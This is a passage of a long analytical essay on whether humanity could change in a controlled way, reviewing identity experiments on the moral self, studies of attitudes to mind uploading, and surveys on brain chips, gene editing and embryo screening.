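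Tabarrok is right that disliking what other people become is not enough to justify stopping them. Someone who dislikes seeing lively 150-year-olds can look away. His examples apply less well when other people's changes remove a person's own options. If employers came to hire only enhanced workers, someone who wanted to remain as they were would lose their living. This is a reason to compensate that person or protect their livelihood, but not yet a reason to forbid enhancement.

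Bostrom's point about free riders suggests that if most people want recognisably human beings to exist in a thousand years, and none of them can secure this alone, they may reasonably agree to pay for it together, as they do for nature reserves. Taxes for nature reserves also fall on people who don't care about nature, so anyone who accepts them can't reject this tax merely because it is compulsory. Tabarrok could reply that the tax would hold back people who had harmed nobody. That burden is small with a 2.5% tax but much larger with a ban.

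### What "controlled" would have to mean

People who say they would accept controlled change may be assuming that they would control it. An arrangement would satisfy their preference for continuity only if it settled who decides, whose consent is needed and how to undo mistakes.

The people who live with a change need the power to alter its course. A dictator or an AI could end competition and still leave everyone else as powerless as the later generations Lewis described. A better arrangement would be for accountable governments to agree to restrain only the most destructive competition and leave other choices to individuals. If no country could leave or defy the agreement, this would still be a singleton. It would have to be strong enough to hold off maximisers for centuries while still letting citizens correct it, and nobody has shown how to build such an arrangement.

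Living adults can consent to changes in themselves. They can't consent for people born later, but they can follow a version of Habermas's rule and make only changes that almost anyone would welcome, whatever their aims in life. This rule would permit improvements to health and memory but few changes to motives. People who prefer to stay as they are would need a right to refuse, even if a majority consented. They would also need an income that did not depend on keeping up with those who changed, since otherwise refusing could bankrupt them, as listening to music did the enjoyers.

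Bostrom suggests safety pacts, in which people who plan to alter their own minds first authorize someone they trust to undo the change if it turns out to be one they would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint an unaltered copy of itself and give that copy a fixed period to decide. A society could similarly let each major change lapse after a trial unless voters renewed it, with some votes reserved for people who had not undergone the change.

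Such a pact works only if the overseers can tell when something has gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, for example, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and whether people can still understand new laws. It would be better to start tracking while people still have enough influence to act on the results.

The time limit on a pact matters because overseers with permanent authority would let one generation rule all later ones. If their authority expires, the founders can protect what they value for a while, but after that they can only leave their descendants able to choose. This could satisfy someone who values lineage or counts self-government among the traits worth keeping, but not someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to stay as it is, because no generation can guarantee that without taking the choice away from every later one.

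## Experiments on what people count as staying the same

Founders trying to protect what they valued would first have to decide which changes in their descendants count as a loss. Psychologists have studied how people make such judgements, though rarely about humanity as a whole. In a typical experiment, volunteers read a short story in which a person, a rock band or an invented country changes, then rate whether it is still the same person, band or country.

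### Moral traits and the true self

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant in 2049 whose surgeons replace damaged parts of his brain with new tissue. Each participant read one of five endings. In one, Jim thinks and acts as he did before. In each of the other four, he loses one ability, either to recognise objects, to remember his past, to want anything, or to tell right from wrong and feel moved by suffering. Participants then rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

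The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind had not changed, 2.7 when he could not recognise objects, and 3.7 both when he had lost his memories and when he had lost his desires. Only the average for losing his conscience, 4.8, was on the "no longer Jim" side of the scale.

Two further experiments used a scale from 0 (no change to who the person is) to 100 (a complete change). In one, 209 Americans imagined pills that each permanently removed a single trait. In the other, 79 Americans imagined meeting a friend after forty years and finding he had changed in various ways.

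| Kind of trait | A pill removes it | It changes over forty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | 61 | 62 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 |
| Memory | 39 | 36 |
| Perception | 38 | 30 |
| Basic cognition, such as attention | Not asked | 38 |

Memory scored much lower than morality, although philosophers since Locke have treated it as central to personal identity. But people care about some memories far more than others. Forgetting one's journeys to work scored 22, less than being cured of short-sightedness (32), while losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53. Similarly, losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19, while losing the ability to recognise one's family scored 69.

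Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people keep track of one another largely to know whom they can trust, so a change of moral character matters most to them. Consistent with this, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that widely shared moral beliefs matter more to identity than controversial ones, through their effect on relationships. In *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept*, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016) propose instead that a trait matters more when people believe it is causally linked to many of a person's other traits. Losing his conscience might then seem serious because it would change so much else about Jim. However, when participants explained their answers about Jim, 61% of those who had read about the lost conscience said that morality itself makes people who they are, while 34% said the same of memory in the amnesia story.

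This research often uses the idea of a "true self", the part of someone that seems to be who they really are deep down. Psychologists have also called it the real, authentic or deep self (Strohminger 2017). Strohminger and Nichols asked 118 Americans to imagine that someone had been reincarnated with their true self intact, and to choose which of two traits was more likely to have survived. Participants chose honesty 89% of the time it came up and intelligence only 38% of the time, whether or not they believed in reincarnation. In the research De Freitas (2018) reviews, people tend to identify someone's true self with whatever they themselves regard as morally good.

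These samples were all American and recruited online, but the main result seems reliable. Feldman and Wong (2025) replicated it in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* and added comparisons with ideology and religion.

### Change for the better and for the worse

In 1848 an accident drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. He had been mild and responsible, but he became so impulsive and foul-mouthed that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers often cite the story as evidence that a large enough change can seem to end a person's existence. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) suspected that the size of the change mattered less than the fact that Gage had changed for the worse.

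Tobia gave 140 people one of two stories. In one, a very kind man called Phineas becomes cruel after an accident, and in the other, a very cruel Phineas becomes kind. Participants then chose between two opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant fully agreeing that Phineas had changed but was still the same person, and 7 meant fully agreeing that he had died and someone else now existed. The average was 3.3 when he became cruel and 2.6 when he became kind.

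A second experiment, with another 140 people, used a story of Parfit's. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He makes his wife promise to hold him to it even if he changes his mind, and tells her that if he loses his ideals she should think of him as no longer existing. Years later he asks her to release him. Tobia also wrote a reversed version, in which the young man wants to keep the land and the old man wants to give it away. The average was 3.6 for the original story and 2.9 for the reversed one.

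Both differences are less than one point, and all four averages are on the "same person" side of the scale. The typical participant thought that even the man who became cruel was probably still Phineas.

Tobia finds the same pattern in Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*. Surgery makes Charlie Gordon, a mentally disabled man, exceptionally intelligent, but he later loses that intelligence. Readers have described the improvement as Charlie's real identity emerging and the decline as a kind of death, although he ends up much as he began. If people judged humanity this way, they might accept an enhanced population as human and still regard its return to our present condition as a kind of ending.

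Improvement can also seem to change who someone is. In the pill experiment, removing psychopathy scored 74 and removing empathy scored 64. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral improvement and moral decline both disrupt identity more than memory loss does. People may still find an improvement less disruptive than an equally large decline.

Researchers can't easily tell what participants mean by "the same person". *One—But Not the Same* argues that people who say someone is not the same person need not be denying numerical identity. Urminsky and Bartels think people have in mind "personal continuity", which differs from both all-or-nothing identity and simple similarity.

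Tobia tried to prevent this confusion by describing one of the two opinions as the belief that Phineas had died. But he acknowledges that participants may still have been exaggerating, as people do when they say "I am not myself today". If so, the results show how people talk about moral decline, but little about when they think someone has ceased to exist.

### Changes people expect or want

In the first experiment in *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (Molouki and Bartels, 2017), 292 people considered forty of their own characteristics and rated how far a change in each would stop them from being themselves, from 0 to 100. The average was 27 for people told that the characteristics would improve, 50 for people told that they would worsen, and 44 for people told only that they would change. People who hear about "changing humanity" without further details may likewise answer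 as if it would get worse.

In the next experiment, 299 people each named one trait they expected to improve, one they expected to stay the same and one they expected to worsen. They then imagined each trait improving, staying the same and worsening. Higher numbers in the table mean they would feel less like themselves.

| What they imagine | Expected it to improve | Expected it to stay the same | Expected it to worsen |
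| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It improves | 19 | 26 | 43 |
| It stays the same | 34 | 18 | 33 |
| It worsens | 69 | 72 | 39 |

For example, people often expected their memories to get worse, and an expected decline disturbed their sense of self only slightly more than half as much as an unexpected one. An unexpected improvement could be as disturbing as an expected decline.

What people wanted also affected the results. When 310 people imagined that a trait they wanted to improve had stayed the same, the average was 33, compared with 15 if it had improved. When they imagined that a trait they wanted to keep had improved anyway, the average was 18, compared with 14 if it had stayed the same. Missing an improvement they wanted disturbed them more than undergoing one they had not asked for. Someone who thinks humanity is still growing up could feel the same about the species, and see a ban on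 enhancement as a break in its history.

Molouki and Bartels ran another experiment, with 399 people, to test whether participants had only been saying how close they would come to the person they would like to be. Half of them rated this closeness, and their answers differed clearly from those of people who rated whether they would still be themselves.

People are more cautious when the improvement comes from a drug. In *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked healthy young people about drugs that would improve their own traits. They were much less willing to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists nineteen traits ranked by how fundamental people considered them. Reflexes and rote memory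 were the least fundamental, and empathy and kindness the most. The most common reason people gave for refusing a drug was that they wanted to remain authentic.

This seems to conflict with Molouki and Bartels, who found that people could imagine becoming morally better with little loss of self. But their study did not say what would cause the improvement, so participants could imagine growing kinder through experience. A pill may seem to change people without their involvement. If that explains the difference, people are applying something like Parfit's strict condition that a change must have the right kind of cause. Alternatively, people may think they are already kind enough not to need a pill.

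Riis and colleagues found that when an advertisement described a drug as *enabling* people's fundamental selves instead of *enhancing* them, people became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. They also found that people's moral views about an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal but not whether they would take it.

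People may also be bad at predicting how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people. Some reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more past change than people ten years younger predicted. In one experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see a band now that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

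Critics have questioned whether this is an illusion. The people who made predictions were not the same people as those who looked back, and memory may exaggerate past change. Asking for a single predicted score can also hide the change people expect. A woman who knows she will probably become either more or less outgoing, but has no idea which, will give her present score as her best guess and so seem to predict no change. The study is a reason not to assume that present tastes will last, but it does not measure very precisely how wrong people are about this. It also covers only ten years of ordinary life, so it is weak evidence about how well anyone could predict the effects of enhancement.

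### Nations, bands and institutions

De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues (2017), in *Normative judgments and individual essence*, looked for the same difference between improvement and decline in things other than people. They told 234 participants about a nation, a band, a university, a conference or a scientific paper in which bad features replaced most of the good ones, or the reverse. In the nation story, for example, the local governments in most regions stopped teaching people to express their opinions freely and taught them to discriminate against one another. Participants rated whether the result was still the same thing, with higher numbers meaning that it was not.

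The average was 5.7 out of 7 after a decline and 5.0 after an improvement, so people leaned towards saying that the nation or band was no longer the same in both cases, but less strongly when it had improved. In Tobia's experiment, by contrast, people mostly regarded Phineas as the same person even after he became cruel. People may be quicker to think that a group has ended than that a person has. But the stories and questions also differed, so the averages from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

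People's views of which changes were improvements depended on their politics. In a second experiment, 244 people read about a conference and a scout club that became either more liberal or more conservative. Conservatives were more likely to say that the organisations had lost their identity when the change was liberal, and liberals were more likely to say so when it was conservative. The correlations were modest, about 0.25 in each case.

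Another experiment, with 640 people, described an invented college in Nazi Germany, the Iserlohn Institute, which taught both ordinary academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Half of the participants read that its real essence was academic, and half that its real essence was Nazi. A new head then removed one kind of course. Among participants told that the essence was academic, the average rating was 6.0 if the college switched entirely to Nazi ideology and 4.5 if it dropped the ideology. The pattern reversed among those told that the essence was Nazi, with averages of 4.0 if the college taught only Nazi ideology and 5.5 if it dropped the ideology.

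People therefore don't always favour improvement. They judge a change by whether it brings out what they take to be the thing's real nature, which they usually assume is good. Someone who holds the traditional conservative view that human beings are selfish and impulsive might think that very kind descendants had stopped being human, while an optimist about human nature might think the same descendants had finally realised humanity's real nature.

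In 2007, the social psychologist Fabio Sani and colleagues devised a questionnaire to measure perceived collective continuity, people's sense that their group persists through time. One part covers cultural continuity, the belief that the group has kept its values and customs. The other covers historical continuity, the belief that the different periods of the group's past are connected and form a single story. Someone who thinks modern England shares few values with the England of 1066, but still sees one country with an eventful history, could score low on the first part and high on the second. The two beliefs correspond roughly to valuing traits and valuing lineage, so a version of the questionnaire about humanity could show which belief is more common.

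In *Visions of Change as Visions of Continuity* (2019), Merlijn Venus, Daan Stam and Daan van Knippenberg surveyed employees of organisations undergoing changes such as mergers, and ran an experiment with business students. People, especially those who felt uncertain about the future, supported a change more when leaders assured them that what defined the organisation would continue.

These assurances worked whether or not they were true, as did the advertisements for enabling drugs. Minsky made a similar promise of continuity when he called robots "our children". Survey respondents may approve of AI more when questions describe it as humanity's descendants than when they describe the same machines as replacements.

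### Attitudes to mind uploading

Most experiments on uploading measure moral approval, not whether people think the original person survives. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, used a story based on one of Moravec's. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy each one's function to a computer. When they finish, the machines shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated, for example, whether he had acted irresponsibly and whether what he did should be illegal.

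In a pilot study of 268 Americans, science fiction enthusiasts were more likely to approve of what the scientist did, while religious people and those who valued moral purity were more likely to condemn him. In the next study, 160 visitors to a public library in Finland read that the scientist had moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no significant difference to their judgments, though with about forty people in each group, the study could have missed a small one. Interest in science fiction and concern for purity had the same effects as in the pilot.

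Across all four studies (952 participants), people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading (2018)*, Laakasuo suggests this is because digital minds could reproduce by dividing, as amoebas do, which would make sexuality obsolete. This explanation is speculative, but it suggests that some people object to losing a part of ordinary human life, whether or not the scientist survives.

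People who feared death and people who condemned suicide were more likely to approve of uploading. If those who condemned suicide had thought the scientist was killing himself, they should have objected more than others. Both groups may have seen uploading as a way to avoid death. To find out, researchers would have to ask people directly whether the man in the computer is the scientist.

A follow-up by the same group linked approval of mind upload to personality. According to PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, approval was higher among people who were readier to manipulate others and among those willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good. Laakasuo pointed out that the sample was a roughly random group of English speakers and that the study was not about self-described transhumanists, so it doesn't show what motivates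 the movement.

In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied what people would want from an upload. They recruited 128 people online, who spent an average of 71 minutes on a website that used film clips to tell the stories of two uploaded characters, Nathan and Simon. Nathan lives as an avatar in a virtual world, and Simon has a physical body. Beforehand, 31% of participants said they were very or extremely aware of mind uploading, and slightly more viewed it favourably than unfavourably.

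Just over half said they would prefer a physical body to life as an avatar, and many others said it depended on the kind of body. Most did not want to be a robot. People saw staying in touch with loved ones as the main benefit of uploading. Thornton and colleagues report that favourable opinions have increased in the last few years, but a sample of 128 is too small to establish a trend.

These answers complicate the view that people are essentially their moral character. An avatar could be as honest and kind as anyone, yet it was the least popular choice. Participants may have thought they would survive as avatars but not enjoy it. A body may also matter more to people when they imagine their own future than when they read about Jim.

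### Whether speed matters

None of these experiments tests whether people would accept a gradual change but reject the same change if it were sudden. Few studies have examined this contrast directly, although it is central to the arguments about uploading and Panickssery's rule.

Strohminger and Nichols come closest to comparing sudden and gradual change. Their participants gave moral change almost the same score when a pill caused it as when it had occurred in a friend at some point over forty years. These scores are weak evidence that speed makes no difference, because the two groups rated different lists of traits and answered differently worded questions. The friend could also have changed suddenly, since participants learned only how he differed at the end.

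Molouki and Bartels did not say how long their changes would take. When they asked 67 other people to imagine the changes happening within one year, the pattern was similar, but they did not compare one year with twenty. In Laakasuo and colleagues' story, the neurons are always replaced one by one, so the study does not test whether people would judge destructive scan-and-copy more harshly, as Wiley and Koene assume many would.

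Researchers could easily design a direct test. They could describe the same person before and after a change, telling some participants that the change took one night and others that it took forty years. They could also vary whether the person approved of each step. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* describes a suggestion by the philosopher Jennifer Rowe that people might be more willing to see the new Gage as the old one if he consciously embraced his new character. Her conjecture is about approval after the change, but the closest evidence, that people feel more like themselves after changes they wanted, is about their wishes beforehand.

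### What the results suggest about the species

If people judged humanity as they judge individuals and nations, they might care more about the direction of change and the moral character of our descendants than about the amount of change. They might accept kind and honest descendants with unfamiliar bodies and much greater intelligence, but reject descendants who looked like us and felt nothing when others suffered. Gains in memory or attention would worry them less than changes in motives.

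Tobia made the change from kind to cruel as large as the change from cruel to kind, so his results show that the direction of a change matters when its size is fixed. They can't show that direction matters more than size. To test that, participants would have to compare a slight decline with an enormous improvement.

The pattern may not apply to a species. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that people favour improvement only in things that seem to have a purpose, such as a band, whose purpose is to make good music. People who think that humanity exists to become wise or good may see moral progress as its fulfilment, while those who think of *Homo sapiens* as one animal species among many may not see it as having any purpose.

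People would also have to agree on what counts as an improvement. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about a scout club, and they would presumably disagree more about a new human nature. If our descendants no longer felt jealousy or no longer cared about their own families, some people would see moral progress and others the loss of what made us human.

A person or a college can also improve without anyone being replaced. Phineas is the same man after his accident, and the story of the Iserlohn Institute includes no deaths. But a species could become kinder on average because someone had sterilised cruel people, and none of these experiments could measure how people would feel about that.

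Finally, judging that something is still the same is different from wanting it to exist. Someone might agree that a society of gentle, intelligent machines deserved to be called human and still prefer to have biological descendants.

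## Surveys of attitudes to human enhancement

The experiments on identity mostly used small samples and stories about invented people. Pollsters have asked larger and more representative groups whether they would want a brain chip for themselves or gene editing for their baby. People's reasons matter as much as the totals, because those who reject brain chips may object only to the surgery or the price, rather than to changing humanity.

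### American opinion since 2014

The best-known American surveys come from Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016) reports a March 2016 survey of 4,726 adults about three technologies for healthy people: gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, brain chips to improve concentration and thinking, and synthetic blood to increase speed, strength and stamina. *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports a November 2021 survey of 10,260 adults, which covered gene editing and brain chips again with slightly different wording.

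| Answer | 2016 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would want a brain chip | 32% | 20% |
| Brain chips meddle with nature and cross a line | 51% | 63% |
| Would want gene editing for their own baby | 48% | 48% |
| Gene editing for babies meddles with nature and crosses a line | 46% | 52% |

Americans became warier of brain chips over those five years, though the new wording may explain some of the change. Their desire for gene editing did not change.

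Opinion on gene editing depends heavily on its purpose. In 2014, 46% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease, while 83% thought doing so to make the baby more intelligent would take medicine too far. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Majority of Americans support human genome editing poll finds*, a later Pew survey of 2,537 adults found that 60% favoured editing to reduce the risk of disease, but 80% still rejected it for increasing intelligence.

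People also answer differently for their own families and for society. In Pew Research Center's *Americans are closely divided over editing a baby's genes* (2022), 48% would want editing to protect their own baby from disease, but only 30% thought its widespread use would be good for society. Another 30% thought it would be bad, and 39% were unsure. So at least 18% of adults would want editing for their own baby but were not convinced that its widespread use would be good. Tyler Cowen worried that such choices, made separately by parents, could leave humanity very different.

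Few people have firm views on human enhancement. In 2021, only 8% of people surveyed had heard a lot about editing babies' genes to prevent disease, and 5% about brain chips for healthy people.

### Restoring an ability and exceeding the normal range

People are much more willing to restore what someone has lost than to take anyone beyond the normal range. The table shows this for three technologies in the United States. The brain chip figures come from Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants*. The embryo screening figures come from *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024).

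| Technology | Use | In favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain chip | Help paralysed people move | 77% |
| Brain chip | Treat mental decline in old age | 64% |
| Brain chip | Search the internet by thought | 25% |
| Gene editing | Treat a serious disease that someone already has | 71% |
| Gene editing | Make a baby more attractive | 5% |
| Embryo screening | Choose an embryo with a lower risk of physical illness | 77% |
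| Embryo screening | Choose an embryo for behavioural traits | 36% |
| Embryo screening | Choose an embryo for physical traits | 30% |

These uses also differ in how serious a need they meet. Paralysis is far worse than having to type a search, so people may be more willing to accept a device that treats it. Sattler and Pietralla (2022), in *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology*, made a fairer comparison by keeping the device the same and changing only its purpose. They recruited 2,179 adults from a panel designed to represent the German population. Half read about devices that stimulate the brain with electricity, and half about interfaces that let the brain control a computer or an artificial limb. Each participant read one description, in which the device was for either treatment or enhancement and was either implanted or worn outside the skull.

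For both devices, participants rated enhancement as less morally acceptable than treatment and were less willing to use the device for it. They also preferred devices that did not need an implant. Each participant saw only one purpose, so the difference can't have come from people trying to look consistent.

Acceptance also falls as the improvement gets larger. Pew Research Center's *Public opinion on the future use of brain implants* reports that 47% of Americans thought it appropriate for an implant to bring people up to their own peak mental ability. Only 39% thought so if the implant took them much higher than their own peak, and 30% if it took them far above any human to date. For synthetic blood, 47% thought it appropriate to bring people up to their own peak, and 28% to take them beyond any known human. Many Americans therefore seem to draw something like Agar's distinction between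 moderate and radical enhancement, though about half reject even the moderate kind.

One reason may be that enhanced people seem less human. In *Human or Robot?*, Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) found that consumers saw people as more like robots and less capable of emotion when they used products to raise their mental abilities beyond normal levels, but not when they used the same products to restore lost abilities. Participants in Pew's focus groups likewise feared a slippery slope towards "superhumans" or human "robots". These reactions fit the experiments in which people cared more about losing a conscience than about losing memory or perception. People might object less to a brain chip that made users cleverer without making them seem colder.

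Attitudes to an enhancement also depend on its purpose. *tDCS for Memory Enhancement* describes a review of 38 studies from Europe, North America and Asia in which the public was moderately to strongly against non-medical uses, and judged them more harshly when the goals were personal than when they were social. *Bottom Up Ethics* describes experiments in which people preferred an enhancer that supported their own effort to one that replaced it.

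### Choosing among embryos

Embryo screening is the form of genetic choice that parents can already buy. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and reads their DNA. For a trait that depends on many genes, such as height, a computer adds up the small effects of thousands of variants to give each embryo a score, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Unlike editing, screening changes no genes, and the couple could have conceived any of the embryos naturally.

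Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 6,823 Americans in January 2022. Each participant answered questions about one of three ways to help a child get into a top-100 college: screening embryos, editing an embryo's genes, or a preparation course for the SAT, a college entrance exam. Participants assumed that the service was free and would raise the child's chance from 3% to 5%. For screening and editing, they also assumed that the procedure was safe and that they were already using IVF.

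| Service | No moral objection | Average stated likelihood of using it | More than 50% likely to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| Embryo screening | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% |

The SAT course is a useful benchmark because it poses no apparent threat to human nature, yet almost a quarter of participants objected to it or were unsure. Some of the resistance to screening and editing may therefore have been an objection to competition for college places. However, participants did not have to consider cost, danger or the discomfort of IVF, which would deter many real parents.

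Meyer and colleagues also told some participants that nine in ten people in their situation used the service, and others that one in ten did. The higher figure made people four or five percentage points more willing to use each service. This small effect would be repeated as each new group of users persuaded others. Meyer and colleagues add that the benefits of screening could build up in the same families over generations, as wealth does.

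In the survey by Furrer and colleagues, 72% of 1,435 Americans approved of embryo screening and 11% disapproved, but 55% were very or extremely worried that it would promote eugenics. To see whether the worries affected approval, Furrer and colleagues gave another 192 people a list of thirteen concerns at either the beginning or the end of the survey. Approval was 71% among those who saw the list last and 43% among those who saw it first. Most of the difference was in uncertainty, which was 19% among those who saw the list last and 43% among those who saw it first. Disapproval was 10% and 14%, respectively.

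The list may have made people think harder, or it may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Either way, many people who approve of screening have not settled their opinion. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of this research, also warns that high approval may reflect first impressions. Reminding people of morality in general doesn't have the same effect. When Sattler and Pietralla asked about moral acceptability first, participants became slightly more willing to use the devices, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

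### Religion, sex, age and country

Americans' views on enhancement differ more by religiosity than by anything else the pollsters measured. In 2021, 81% of highly religious Americans said brain chips for healthy people would be meddling with nature, compared with half of the least religious. Some 72% of the highly religious said the same about gene editing to prevent disease, while 64% of the least religious considered it no different from other efforts at self-improvement.

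Women are more cautious than men. In 2021, 61% of women and 50% of men thought widespread use of brain chips would be bad for society, and only 6% of women and 20% of men thought it would be good.

Age has a less consistent effect. After Pew Research Center controlled for religion, education and sex, the youngest and oldest adults were about equally likely to want a brain chip. Meyer and colleagues found that people under 35 had the same moral views as everyone else but were more willing to use embryo screening (48% against 43%) and gene editing (41% against 34%), perhaps because they are more likely to imagine using a service for future parents. In 2021, people with a child under 18 were less likely than adults overall to say they would want gene editing to protect a baby from disease (42% against 48%).

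Graduates were more willing than others to screen embryos for educational success (48% versus 40%). They may want children who resemble them, as Cowen suggested parents do. If they also have better access to the technology, screening could widen existing differences between families.

Countries are hard to compare because researchers have asked different questions. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of Attitudes toward Willingness to Use Enhancement Technologies*, Nakazawa, Mori and colleagues (2022) asked 1,258 people in Japan about four enhancements, and about 20% were willing to use them. About the same share of Americans would want a brain chip, but the Japanese study included less invasive methods.

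Surveys that ask the same questions in many countries find broadly similar attitudes to genetic enhancement. In 2019 and 2020, Pew Research Center found that majorities in the United States and many other places accepted editing a baby's genes to treat serious disease but thought that editing for intelligence went too far. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of people in 185 countries in which only 18% agreed with gene editing for intelligence. They also cite a 2017 survey of eleven countries that found very little intention to use gene editing to improve children's memory and learning, with little difference between countries.

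Meyer and colleagues suggest that acceptance may have grown since then, because 41% of their participants had no moral objection to gene editing. But their figure could be higher even if nobody had changed their mind, because they asked about "medical and nonmedical traits" together, and having no moral objection to a technology is a weaker position than agreeing with its use.

### How many objections concern humanity itself

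When pollsters suggest worries about human enhancement, most of the ones Americans agree with are practical. In 2021, 78% expected that people would use brain chips before anyone fully understood the effects on health, and 84% expected that some people would use gene editing in morally unacceptable ways. Majorities thought that both technologies would widen the gap between rich and poor. In addition, 60% thought that most people would feel pressure to get brain chips, and 73% thought that most parents would feel pressure to use gene editing.

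A safe, free and voluntary technology would answer these worries, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted humanity to stay as it is. The statement closest to that wish is that enhancement "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross". More than half of Americans chose it for each technology in 2021, but this result probably exaggerates the concern for humanity. The only other choice was that people are always trying to better themselves and enhancement is no different, so anyone who just thought brain chips too dangerous had a reason to choose the statement about nature.

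People's own words are better evidence. For *U.S. public opinion on the future use of gene editing*, Pew Research Center asked the 30% of adults who found gene editing morally unacceptable to explain why, and let them give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of those who objected | Share of all adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It would alter God's plan | 34% | 10% |
| It goes against nature or crosses a line | 26% | 8% |
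| Someone might abuse it | 9% | 3% |
| It might have unintended consequences | 8% | 2% |
| It is unnatural or unnecessary for healthy people | 5% | 2% |
| Another reason | 28% | 8% |
| No reason given | 27% | 8% |

No category covers the fear that people would stop being human. Some respondents who mentioned nature may have had this fear. Some who mentioned God may have had it too, since people who believe God designed human beings have a reason to keep the design. If everyone in both groups had it, and the groups did not overlap, they would make up 18% of adults. The same calculation for brain chips, which 37% found morally unacceptable, gives 15%.

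The questions about the size of an improvement roughly test whether people want to preserve the species as it is. Acceptance was 17 percentage points lower for brain chips, and 19 points lower for synthetic blood, when the improvement would exceed every human so far than when it would restore people's own peak ability. People who accept the smaller improvement but reject the larger one seem to want abilities to stay within the human range, though some may instead think that superhuman abilities would be dangerous or unfair.

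Perhaps a tenth to a fifth of Americans, then, object to these technologies because they fear losing something essentially human. The true figure could be higher, because people asked for a reason may give the first one that comes to mind, and those who liken enhanced people to robots may not tell a pollster. Another 40% were unsure whether gene editing was morally acceptable, some of whom may share the fear. But even if the estimate is too low by half, most opposition to enhancement is not evidence that people want to preserve the species as it is.

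People can support enhancement and still care whether humanity continues. Before answering, everyone in the 2016 survey read that edited genes could pass to later generations and that "over the long term this could change the genetic characteristics of the population". Almost half still wanted editing for their own baby. They may have thought that healthier descendants would be just as human.

When the pollsters raised the point again in a separate question, however, 49% said gene editing would be less acceptable if it changed the genetic makeup of the whole population. Some people may not have considered this consequence until asked about it. Others may not mind changing their own child but object to changing everyone. Pollsters would have to ask people for their reasons to tell which explanation applies.

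### Whether control makes a difference

Some of Pew's questions bear on the claim that people would accept changes to humanity if they could control them. In 2021, 59% said brain chips would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off. For gene editing, 53% said it would be more acceptable if only consenting adults could have it, and 48% if the effects did not pass to later generations. In 2016, 51% said brain chips would be less acceptable if the effects were permanent. Focus group participants broadly agreed that nobody should be enhanced against their will.

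Consent and reversibility therefore matter to many people, as they do in Bostrom's conditions and Blackford's plan to pause and take stock. But someone who finds a brain chip more acceptable with an off switch may still refuse it. The questions also cover only control by the person who undergoes the change, not a change that takes many generations, each of which approves the next step.

People may also change in ways that no individual chooses. In July 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University asked American adults how AI would affect human capacities and behaviour by 2035. About half (52%) expected deep or revolutionary change. Only 9% thought the changes would be mostly for the better, while 25% thought they would be mostly for the worse and 41% expected a fairly equal mix of good and bad.

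Respondents were more negative than positive about the future of people's social intelligence, ability to act independently, willingness to think deeply and sense of purpose. The survey covered everyday use of AI, not enhancement, and respondents who expect people to think less deeply may not expect them to be less human. Still, the results suggest that some Americans think AI threatens valued human traits even though it does not alter the body. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, raises the same concern.

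### What the law forbids and what parents do

Most people judge genetic changes by their purpose, but many countries regulate them according to whether children can inherit them. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter descendants' genes. About thirty countries have ratified it, though Britain and Germany never signed. According to Meyer and colleagues, some 70 countries do not permit heritable gene editing.

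Editing an embryo to prevent disease would break the treaty's rule, although 60% of Americans in the later Pew survey approved of that use. Giving a healthy adult a drug that made them far more intelligent would not break it, because their children would not inherit the effect. The rule makes sense for someone who wants to keep the present kind of human being, since a change that is not inherited leaves the species as it was.

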